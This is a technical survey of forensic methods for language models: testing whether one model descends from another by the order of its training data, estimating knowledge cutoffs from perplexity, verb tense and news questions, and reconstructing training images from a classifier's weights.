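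The Pythia models make unusually good references for one another. *Pythia* (2023) describes two copies of the family, one trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The two copies learned from nearly the same text in different orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a deduplicated Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights on 20 million tokens of its own training data. The p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with a Llama 3 model, which was trained on different data, and $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with the Pythia model of the same size trained on the full Pile.

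### Why a tiny correlation is enough

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.01, an investigator who used the adjusted likelihoods to guess which of two sequences came later would be right only about 50.3% of the time. The test can still succeed on examples that are "forgotten" in Jagielski and colleagues' sense because it does not require a conclusion about any single example.

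If the suspect is independent, the correlation in a sample of $n$ sequences varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. A p-value of 1 in 100 million corresponds to about 5.6 standard deviations, so the sample has to satisfy $\rho\sqrt n = 5.6$, or $n = (5.6/\rho)^2$:

| True correlation | Sequences needed for a p-value of $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 310,000 |
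| 0.001 | 31 million |

Kuditipudi and colleagues report that one data-center GPU takes about 75 minutes to compute the likelihoods of a million 64-token sequences under a model with 6.9 billion weights. At that speed, 310,000 sequences would take less than half an hour and 31 million would take about a day and a half.

The test also works without the weights, through a service that returns probabilities, and text output alone can be enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave an OLMo model the first 16 tokens of each of 3 million sequences and checked whether the next token it generated matched the one in the sequence. A single attempt per sequence gave a p-value of 0.00016.

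### Results on fine-tuned models

The most important models to test are those that someone has trained further. Kuditipudi and colleagues collected 12 descendants of OLMo models and 29 descendants of Pythia models from the public repository Hugging Face. Developers had made these descendants by fine-tuning on example conversations or human preferences, or by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The samples contained 100,000 sequences for Pythia and 1 million to 5 million for OLMo.

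All 12 OLMo descendants had p-values below $10^{-4}$, and nine were below $10^{-13}$. Of the 29 Pythia descendants, 25 had p-values of $10^{-8}$ or less. For some of these, Kuditipudi and colleagues tried three versions of the transcript (each of the two passes through the data, and both together), but multiplying the p-values by 3 corrects for the multiple tries.

All four exceptions were small models, with about 1.4 billion weights. One still had a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The other three had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64, which is little or no evidence of descent. These three had also become much worse at predicting the original pretraining text, with a loss between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. The typical probability they gave to the correct next token had fallen from 1 in 20 to between 1 in 90 and 1 in 270.

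Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that someone could escape detection this way only by badly degrading the model. That may be too strong, because a model with a high loss on general web text may still be good at the job its owner fine-tuned it for, and one of the three models, judging by its name, was a specialist in finance. Size also seems to matter. One company released versions with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion weights, all apparently fine-tuned on the same synthetic instructions. With the full transcript, their p-values were 0.03, $1.6 \times 10^{-12}$ and $5.9 \times 10^{-36}$. Someone trying to evade detection with a large model would probably have to damage it more than the owners of those three small models damaged theirs, although none of those owners was trying to hide anything.

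Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the Pythia orders against six models that were not trained in those orders, and every p-value was above 0.1, consistent with the theory. One of the six was a Pythia model that seems to have had the same data in a different random order. Tests based on similar behavior can fail when models are trained separately on similar data. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare two models' outputs to test whether one descends from the other. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied that method to the two 1.4-billion-weight Pythia models, which come from separate runs, the pair's similarity score was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 for a fine-tune of one of them. Learning from similar text can make two models give similar answers, but it wouldn't make their likelihoods follow the same random order.

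### How long the order remains detectable

Fine-tuning usually adds far less data than pretraining, so continued pretraining is a harder test. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether the order of the data from the first 70,000 steps of a Pythia run could still be detected after another 70,000 steps. With 40,000 sequences, the p-value for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was about $2 \times 10^{-66}$, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.09. The effect was weaker in smaller models.

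The order of one pass through the data can also remain detectable after a second pass in a different order. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass, and a test for the order of the first pass still gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$, though it required 64 million tokens of queries. For a later OLMo version, which had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, 256 million tokens of queries gave a p-value below $10^{-4}$. In a tiny model trained on ten passes through a set of children's stories, the orders of the last four or five passes were generally detectable.

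The learning rate also affects how strong a trace an example leaves. Jagielski and colleagues cut the learning rate of an image classifier tenfold partway through training. The classifier forgot examples from just before the cut more slowly than examples from just after it, because the small later updates did little to overwrite the large earlier ones. If the learning rate falls during training, the last examples might therefore leave a fainter trace than somewhat earlier ones. A rank correlation measures only the overall upward trend, so it would weaken if likelihood rose with training step and then fell. This may partly explain why the order of the first pass was easier to detect than that of the second in the deduplicated 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model (p-values of about $10^{-173}$ and $10^{-38}$), although the second pass was also incomplete.

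The size of the training set probably also matters. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized inserted texts less than models trained on 100 billion, when the texts were repeated the same number of times. The p-values imply a correlation of about 0.08 for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and about 0.008 for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, trained on about 4 trillion. A tenfold drop in the correlation means the test needs a hundred times as many sequences. Some of the drop may be due to the reference, since OLMo 2 has no twin trained on the same text. But a developer who trains on tens of trillions of tokens will probably need an even larger sample.

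### A model that contradicts its documentation

Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude from the test that EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), which researchers often use to study training, was probably trained on the standard Pile and mislabeled. The model's page lists the deduplicated Pile as its training data, but they found no correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91). They did find a correlation with the order of the standard Pile (p = $1.2 \times 10^{-60}$). An older upload of the deduplicated model matched its label (p = $3 \times 10^{-79}$).

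*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a write-up on a personal website, reports that the current files for the standard model are copies or near copies of those for the deduplicated one. The two models' current weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with about 0.45 for the older uploads. This fits the test results, in which both current uploads matched the standard order almost equally well. But the write-up treats the deduplicated files as sound and the standard ones as corrupt, whereas the order test implies that the deduplicated label is the wrong one.

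Comparing files can show that two uploads contain the same model, but not which data produced it. The order test addresses that question directly, and a p-value of $10^{-60}$ rules out a chance error. A mistake in reconstructing one of the transcripts is more plausible, but the same two transcripts gave the expected results for the other Pythia models. Re-running a short stretch of training from an early checkpoint on each dataset would settle the question directly.

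### Weaker tests on generated text

The test above needs the suspect model's likelihoods on chosen text. Kuditipudi and colleagues also devised two much weaker tests for descent, which use text the suspect has produced, such as social media posts, and need no access to the model itself.

One test relies on the tendency of language models to repeat phrases from their training data, especially recent data. It counts how many sequences of up to eight tokens the model's generated text shares with each training batch, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. For an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, 1.28 million tokens of generated text gave a median p-value of 0.025, and 19.2 million tokens gave 0.00026. For the finished model, which had trained for 43,000 more steps, the p-value was 0.29 even with 19.2 million tokens.

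The other test requires the developer to repeat the end of the training run several times from a late checkpoint, with the data in a new random order each time. The developer then checks whether the text is more likely under the original model than under the retrained ones. In experiments on tiny models, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. The test stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% as much data as was used in pretraining.

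For larger models, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing versions of OLMo 2, which were trained on the same data in different orders during their final stage. With 640 tokens, the median p-value for the 7-billion-weight model was 0.0014, but the results varied widely. Because there were only two alternatives, the original would rank first a third of the time by chance. Any smaller p-value depends on assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, which the main test doesn't require, and the developer has to estimate the distribution's spread from two models.

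### What the order test can't establish

The main limit of the order test is that it requires the transcript. Most developers keep theirs secret, so an outsider usually can't run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test would remain valid because randomly shuffling the whole dataset also randomly shuffles each part of it.

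The guarantee fails if the developer didn't shuffle the data. Suppose a run used difficult web text first and simple textbooks last. Almost any language model would predict the later text better, so even an unrelated model could show a strong correlation. Using a reference model would remove some of this correlation but not necessarily all, since models differ in how well they predict each kind of text. Developers who train in phases can avoid the problem by testing within a single phase, provided they shuffled the data in it.

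The guarantee also assumes that the transcript is accurate. A dishonest developer could sort its own data by the likelihoods a rival's model assigns to it and present the result as the order of its training run, which would produce an almost perfect correlation. To rule this out, a developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the transcript with a third party before the rival's model exists.

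A low p-value shows that the suspect model isn't independent of a particular training order, but this doesn't quite prove that it is a copy of a particular model. The Pythia family comes in two copies, and all the models in each copy saw their data in the same order, so the test alone can't tell which size of model a fine-tune came from. Training a new model on a lot of text generated by the original could, in principle, also pass on some of the correlation.

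An inspector could use the test to confirm that a model was trained on the declared data in the declared order. But the trace survives fine-tuning, so the result would be the same if the developer had later trained the model on undeclared data. A high p-value also proves little, as the three damaged fine-tunes show. The test can't reconstruct an unknown run, because it compares a model with an order that someone already has. That order is the sequence of training steps, which needn't follow the dates of the texts.

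### Recency in a model's activations

A different kind of experiment suggests that a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces for each token, might reveal something about the order of training data without a full transcript. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether the activations for a name depend on how recently the model trained on it.

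They used facts about 16,000 historical figures and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about them in pretraining. They divided the figures into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, on one group after another, making five passes through each. Then they gave the final model a new question about each figure, such as what the string stands for, and recorded its activations.

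The average activations of the six groups, projected onto a suitable plane, lay nearly on a straight line in the order of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose one axis of this plane to separate the first group from the last, which guaranteed that those two would be far apart but did not force the middle four into the right order. They computed the axis from two fine-tuning runs, and it also put the groups in order in two other runs with different names.

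Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take activations as input, to test whether they could tell when a model had seen individual names in training. A probe distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy on names left out of its own training, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighboring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The result also held in Qwen2.5 models, and a probe reached about 85% in an 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned by a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

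A probe might be detecting only that the model is more confident about names from recent training. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues selected early and late groups of names that matched on six statistics of the activations, including their overall size, and trained new probes on them. In a separate test, they matched the groups on seven statistics of the model's outputs, including measures of confidence. In each test, accuracy fell by more than the smaller sample could explain at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on the uncertainty and variety of longer generated answers lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but most of the signal remained. Probes did no better than chance when the labels were random, when the model had not been fine-tuned, or when all the groups had been mixed together from the start.

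The signal doesn't simply measure when a name was seen. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on one of the groups again at the end, it moved to the most recent position, so the activations don't record when a name first appeared. Training a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it towards the recent end. They also followed the six stages with 30 passes through all the groups mixed together. Every name was then equally recent, but a probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with 63% accuracy.

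The signal is also tied more to names than to individual training examples. In a separate experiment, every name appeared in both training stages, but with different questions. Probes identified the stage in which a particular question appeared only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data removed the signal completely.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to pretraining. The experiments used small models, a constant learning rate and no weight decay. Each group of names also appeared in one continuous block of training, whereas a shuffled pretraining run scatters mentions of a person throughout. To use a probe, an investigator must also already know when some examples appeared in training.

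Krasheninnikov and colleagues point to a possible way around the last problem. The direction that separated the fifth group from the sixth also put the earlier groups in the right order. An investigator could fine-tune a released model on two batches of invented names, find the direction that separates them, and see where names from pretraining fall along it. They haven't tried this. Because extra training has the same effect as recency, the method might date a famous name that appears millions of times as more recent than an obscure name from the final week of training.

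## Estimating when a model's knowledge ends

The order test concerns training steps rather than calendar dates, and it needs a transcript that outsiders rarely have. Dates are easier to investigate, because a text that reports an event can't be older than the event. An investigator can ask a model about events from successive months and look for the point where it stops answering correctly.

### Three dates that need not agree

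A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its knowledge or training data. The newest training document may have a different date, which outsiders usually can't check. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate effective cutoff for each source, which is the date of the version the model fits best. A model trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia might still fit the 2019 versions of most articles best.

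Developers often state cutoffs vaguely or not at all. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *RE-SEARCH* that DeepSeek disclosed only that it had collected some of the data for V4-Flash by about May 2025. They found no stated cutoff for one of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models. A stated cutoff can also be much older than the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists January 2025 as Google's cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model still on sale in September 2026. The release date of open weights is therefore only an upper limit on how recent their training data can be, and the data often ends much earlier.

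### Finding the version a model fits best

Cheng and colleagues measure a model's surprise at a text by its perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log-likelihood per token. If three tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect dated texts. For Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most-edited articles, each in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. For news, they took 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020.
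2. Compute the model's perplexity on the opening of each text (512 tokens for Wikipedia, 256 for news).
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the model's lowest is 0 and its highest is 1.
5. Find the month where perplexity is lowest, or, for news, where it starts to rise.

Each month of the Wikipedia set contains updated versions of articles on the same topics, so the lowest point shows which version the model fits best. The news set has different articles each month, so the sign of a cutoff is a lasting rise.

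Cheng and colleagues tested the method on models with known or described training data. For every model they tested, perplexity on the *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, when the web pages in the Pile end. However, they tested only models whose web data ended by 2020, and the news changed abruptly that spring because of the pandemic. Without a model trained on newer data as a control, it is hard to know how distinct the rise would be in an ordinary year.

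The models trained only on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. Newer models fitted much older versions than their documentation suggested. RedPajama, for example, had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for copies of the same articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. They found two causes. First, new web crawls contain many old pages. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Second, developers' software for removing duplicates missed many copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. Older versions of an article could therefore appear several times, while the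 official 2023 copy appeared once.

The Pile avoided this problem partly because its creators deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

The method is otherwise fairly robust. Smaller models gave noisier curves with the same minimum, and 100 articles per month gave consistent results. The method needs token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute.

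### Verb tense and outdated facts

The version of Wikipedia that a model fits best can be years older than the newest document in its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two dates in 13 pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. The perplexity method missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average. Its estimates were six months early for the models trained on the Pile and three to five years early for the rest. Cheng and colleagues designed the method to date a model's knowledge of one source, so these errors are not entirely a failure of the method.

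van Adrichem and colleagues propose a simpler test. They give the model a phrase such as "In 2019 there" and compare the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the second group is more likely is the model's implied current year. This works because people write about past years in the past tense, so the balance of tenses for a given year depends on when most of the text mentioning it was written.

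The implied year was off by an average of 0.85 years, with eight of the 13 estimates too early and one too late. This is only modestly better than answering 2023 every time, which would have given an average error of 1.15 years because all the models had data ending in either 2020 or 2023. The test still separated the two groups. Models with data ending in 2020 had implied years of 2019 or 2020, and the others ranged from 2021 to 2024. Adding a month to the phrase reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but put one model's current date in January 2029.

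In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of outdated knowledge in models' activations. They collected 1,342 facts that change over time, such as who coaches a football club or heads a government, and trained linear probes to detect which facts had changed since a model's training. In six models, the probes ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 83% to 95% of the time. Measures of the models' uncertainty did no better than chance.

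A model can't contain a record of a change that happened after its training, so the probe may instead detect signs that a fact was likely to change. Coaches, for example, lose their jobs more often than companies change owners. Comparing models rules out some explanations of this kind. Elbadry and colleagues gave the same questions to pairs of models, one trained before a change and one after it. The probe score was higher in the earlier model at least 97.5% of the time, so it depends on the model as well as the question.

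The probe's scores, plotted against the year in which each fact changed, crossed zero near each model's cutoff. But the facts used to train the probe were labeled using each model's assumed cutoff, so the probe is better suited to checking a proposed date than to finding an unknown one.

### Audits by question and answer

Investigators without access to token probabilities can ask a model about the news. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week. An AI system drafted about 8,400 candidates from news reports, and the researchers kept only questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the reports appeared. They rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo, for example. A second run of the same AI system scored each of the tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those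 of two human annotators.

An algorithm then divided each model's scores into stretches with different averages. It doesn't need to know the number of stretches in advance, so it can find more than one drop. The table below gives the last major drop for six models, from the paper and the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Date the model gives when asked | Last major drop in scores |
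|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | None listed | January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | None listed | December 2024 |

The date a model states is the least reliable guide to when its knowledge ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that fine-tuning was the main source of the year OLMo 2 models stated. When they added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the stated year moved to 2223, while the year implied by the models' verb tense stayed at 2022.

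Several models also had an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have had its main pretraining on data up to early 2023, followed by selective updates. But the same February 2023 drop appears in models from seven developers, including Amazon, Google and Mistral, which makes a common cause more likely. The drop may come partly from the questions. Claude Opus 4.5, which answered questions about 2024 well, scored 1.71 on the questions for February 2023, 1.11 on those for March and 1.54 by May. An investigator should compare a model with others on the same questions before treating a drop as evidence of how it was trained.

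*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimates when models' knowledge ends by testing their recall of market outcomes. Jia asked each model how the market had moved in a given month, repeating the question 20 times in most cases. The effective cutoff was the last month for which the model claimed to recall an outcome in more than 10% of its answers. Jia also checked the recalled outcomes against the real ones. Three small Llama models were right no more than half the time, so Jia treated their answers as guesses and gave them no cutoff.

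The other 12 models had cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven had an official date, and Jia's estimate was three to eight months earlier for five, the same for one and a month later for one. For GPT-5.5, he estimated June 2025 against an official date of December 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, both Jia and Pęzik and colleagues arrived at June 2024, seven months before Google's stated date. One estimate used market movements and the other used news, so their agreement is good evidence that the model's usable knowledge thins out around June 2024.

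Jia estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's knowledge cutoff was July 2025, two months after the date in DeepSeek's disclosure. The dates don't necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek was describing only some of its data. The evidence for the extra two months is also weak. Jia's estimate depends on how often a model claims to recall an outcome in a given month, and a model that guessed "up" or "down" for June and July would get both right a quarter of the time. His 10% threshold mattered little for most models, but other thresholds moved one model's cutoff by up to nine months. Changing how randomly the models chose their words moved another model's cutoff by four months.

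### What knowledge and ignorance each show

If a model can answer questions about an unpredictable event, some of its training data must date from after the event. Suppose an investigator asks 20 questions about events in one month, each with four possible answers, and the model gets 15 right. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac14\right)^k\left(\tfrac34\right)^{20-k} \approx 3.8\times10^{-6},$$

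or about 4 in a million. An investigator who tested 50 different months and reported only the best one should multiply this by 50, which still gives only about 1 in 5,000.

The calculation assumes that someone without later information could do no better than chance. If an informed guesser could get half the questions right, the probability of 15 or more correct answers would be about 2%. The best way to check for predictable questions is to give the same ones to a model known to be older. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes three families of models trained only on text from before fixed dates. If such a model does well on questions about later events, the questions are too predictable.

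A model's failure to answer questions about a given month is much weaker evidence about its training data than correct answers would be. Suppose a model trained on data from that month learned only one in ten of the facts an investigator asks about, and guesses the rest. On 20 four-choice questions, it would average 6.5 correct answers, compared with 5 for a model with no data from that month. The standard deviation of such a score is about 2, so the investigator couldn't tell the two models apart. With about 300 questions, the better-informed model's expected score would be three standard deviations above chance.

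This matters most for the last months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years and a crawl made soon afterwards captures only a fraction of the eventual coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's scores fell gradually, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 over the next three months. They rose to 0.46 in April 2025, then fell almost to zero from June. Gemma 3 27B, which still attempted about half the questions on events after its last major drop, scored only 0.03 on the April questions. The April result therefore suggests that some of Claude Opus 4.5's data came from that month or later, although the algorithm placed its main drop in January. Anthropic's stated cutoff of August 2025 could also be accurate, since little may have been written about the most recent events when the data was collected.

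### What can spoil the inference

Some problems make the data look newer than they are, while others make them look older:

| Problem | Likely error | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The model can search the web | Too late | Run the weights offline |
| The events were predictable | Too late | Give the questions to an older model |
| Coverage of recent months is thin | Too early | Ask many questions about widely reported events |
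| Fine-tuning taught the model to decline questions about recent events | Too early | Count refusals separately, or use log-likelihoods |
| A system prompt gives the model a date | Either way | Remove the prompt, or test several dates |

Jia warns that several recent commercial services turn on search tools by default, which would make any test of memory meaningless. Refusals can be just as misleading. Grok-4 declined 77% of the questions after its scores dropped, compared with 6.5% before. The scores alone don't show whether it lacked the knowledge or had learned not to use it.

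A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or customer places before the user's question. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave one OLMo 2 model system prompts that each declared one of 351 years. The model repeated the declared year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. That model had trained with prompts of this kind. Other models were less consistent, and in one large Qwen model the implied year matched the prompt about half the time.

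Instructing a model to answer as if from an earlier date only partly hides what it knows. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, using questions they could answer correctly without the instruction. On direct questions about whether the world had changed, the models kept to the earlier date 65% to 81% of the time. On questions where the later event mattered only indirectly, as a cause, they did so 39% to 62% of the time. Having the models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it raised that rate to between 59% and 70%.

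An investigator who suspects a hidden instruction of this kind should therefore ask about the consequences of recent events. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may also help, since it reduced GPT-4o's compliance with the instruction on the indirect questions from 51% to 25%. An investigator who has the weights can run the model without the instruction. Fine-tuning that suppresses recent knowledge, or adds a little of it, would be harder to deal with.

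### What a cutoff dates

A model's knowledge of an unpredictable event shows that its training continued after the event. A few good questions can therefore refute a developer's claim to have finished the model before that date. But the answers don't show which stage of training supplied the knowledge. The developer could have started training after the newest document appeared, or added recent text to a model that was already years old.

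OLMo 2 is an example of the second possibility. Its developers pretrained it on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated set. Between the two stages, the year implied by verb tense moved from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-weight model and from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-weight one. An investigator with only the final model would have dated it by the smaller set.

The oldest information a model has learned doesn't reveal when its training began. A developer can train on text from 2016 in any later year, and the effects of the first training examples fade as training continues. A cutoff also doesn't indicate how much training took place. One model could have trained on 100 billion tokens and another with the same cutoff on 10 trillion. The larger run would probably teach a model more about each month, but so would a larger network or a better selection of news.

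## Reconstructing training examples from a classifier's weights

For some small networks, an investigator can recover approximate copies of the training examples without a transcript or a list of suspected examples to check. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues showed this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) for image classifiers that choose between two classes. Their method works backwards from an equation that the classifier's weights come to satisfy if training continues long after it gets every example right.

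### The weights as a sum of gradients

A two-class classifier with weights $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into one number, $\Phi(\theta; x)$, whose sign gives the class. Each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, so $q_i = y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is positive when the classifier is right about it. A small positive $q_i$ means that the example is close to the decision boundary. With the usual loss, which sums $\ln(1+e^{-q_i})$ over the examples, a step of gradient descent adds

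$$\eta \sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{q_i}}\; y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

to the weights. Once every answer is right, the classifier can still lower the loss by making its outputs larger, so the weights keep growing. The fraction then shrinks roughly as $e^{-q_i}$, and an example with $q = 15$ contributes about 150 times less than one with $q = 10$. Late updates therefore come almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary, and in time they determine the direction of the whole weight vector.

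Haim and colleagues rely on earlier theorems that make this argument exact. The theorems cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. Networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, qualify if they have no biases after the first layer and no connections that skip layers. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights of such a network converge in direction to a vector $\theta$ that satisfies the stationarity condition

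$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\lambda_i$ is a multiplier that measures how much example $i$ contributes. If we scale the weights so that the examples nearest the boundary have $q_i = 1$, then $\lambda_i$ is zero for every example with a larger $q_i$. We say the nearest examples lie on the margin, and only they contribute to the final weights.

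The simplest case is a linear classifier, $\Phi(w; x) = w \cdot x$, whose gradient is just $x$. Suppose the training examples are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ with label $+1$, and $(-3,0)$ with label $-1$. The weights converge to the direction of $w = (1,0)$, and

$$(1,0) = \tfrac12 (1,1) + \tfrac12 (1,-1).$$

The third example has $q = 3$, so it has a multiplier of zero and can't be recovered from this equation.

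### Counting equations and unknowns

An investigator who has the weights knows $\theta$ and can compute $\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta; x)$ for any input. The unknowns are the examples and their multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with $m$ random candidate inputs, label half of them $+1$ and half $-1$, and adjust the candidates and multipliers to minimize

$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert^2.$$

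They penalize negative multipliers and, for images, pixel values outside the valid range. They set $m$ to twice the number of training examples, but a rough upper limit on the number of examples would be enough.

Each weight or bias gives one equation. MNIST digits have 784 pixels, so a classifier for them with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has 784,000 weights in the first layer, 1,000 biases, 1,000,000 weights in the second layer and 1,000 in the last. That makes 1,786,000 equations. If the network trained on 500 digits, there are 392,000 unknown pixels and 500 unknown multipliers. Even with 1,000 candidates, there are 785,000 unknowns, still fewer than the number of equations.

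Haim and colleagues offer this count as an intuitive reason to expect success, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The equations are nonlinear, so they can have several separate solutions, and many of them may repeat the same information. In a network with one hidden layer, the equation for the incoming weights $w_j$ of neuron $j$ is

$$w_j = v_j \sum_{i\,:\,j \text{ active on } x_i} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

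where $v_j$ is the neuron's outgoing weight and the sum covers the examples for which the neuron's output isn't zero. If 1,000 neurons are all active on the same examples, their equations contain the same sum 1,000 times. That sum doesn't determine the examples in it. In the linear case above, a single example at $(1,0)$ would have produced the same weights, and so would the pair $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$. Neurons that respond to one example but not to another add real information, but the raw count doesn't show how many of these there are.

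### What the search recovered

Haim and colleagues first trained a classifier on 20 points on a circle with alternating labels. Their search started from 100 random points and used no penalty based on knowledge of the data. It recovered all 20 training points with a little noise. An older method, which looks for the inputs that produce the classifier's most extreme outputs, recovered seven.

Haim and colleagues then trained one classifier to tell odd from even digits using 500 MNIST images, and another to tell animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. After a million passes through their training images, the classifiers correctly classified 88.0% and 77.6% of new images, respectively. From each, the search produced dozens of slightly noisy but recognizable copies of training images. Viewing the first-layer weights as pictures revealed no more than three or four. They scored the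 copies with structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and treated scores above 0.4 as good. The good copies were of images on or near the margin, as the theory predicts.

The method also worked in some cases the theorems don't cover. It recovered images from a network with biases in every layer, from one trained on small batches, and from networks trained for only 10,000 passes. It was more sensitive to the starting weights, and worked best when those in the first layer started very close to zero. Haim and colleagues also tried ordinary starting values on sets of 10 and 50 images, and the copies were worse. They suspect that small starting weights make training converge faster. The equation also has no term for starting values, so whatever remains of them acts as noise.

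Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, which gives 100,000 candidates for a set of 500 images, and found the good ones by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker, who wouldn't have those images, would have found it harder to pick out the good candidates. For the points on the circle, Haim and colleagues could instead discard near duplicates and candidates with small multipliers, which requires no knowledge of the data.

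### More classes, other losses and weight decay

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*. For a classifier with many classes, each example has one multiplier for every wrong class, and the condition becomes

$$\theta = \sum_i \sum_{j \ne y_i} \lambda_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta\big[\Phi_{y_i}(\theta; x_i) - \Phi_j(\theta; x_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is now the number of the correct class and $\Phi_j$ is the output for class $j$.

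They also extended it to other losses and to training with weight decay. This version starts from the balance at a minimum that Wang and Gong used to find the penalty, except that here the data are the unknowns. For the summed loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the balance is

$$\kappa\,\theta = -\sum_i \ell'_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the slope of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's output. This has the same form as the stationarity condition, with $-\ell'_i/\kappa$ in place of $\lambda_i y_i$. It doesn't require a particular loss, a homogeneous network or endless training.

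Buzaglo and colleagues found that weight decay increased both the number and the quality of the training examples they could reconstruct. A likely reason is that weight decay lets the weights settle into an exact balance at a finite size and removes the influence of their starting values. Developers usually choose weight decay to improve performance on new data, so they may expose their training data without intending to.

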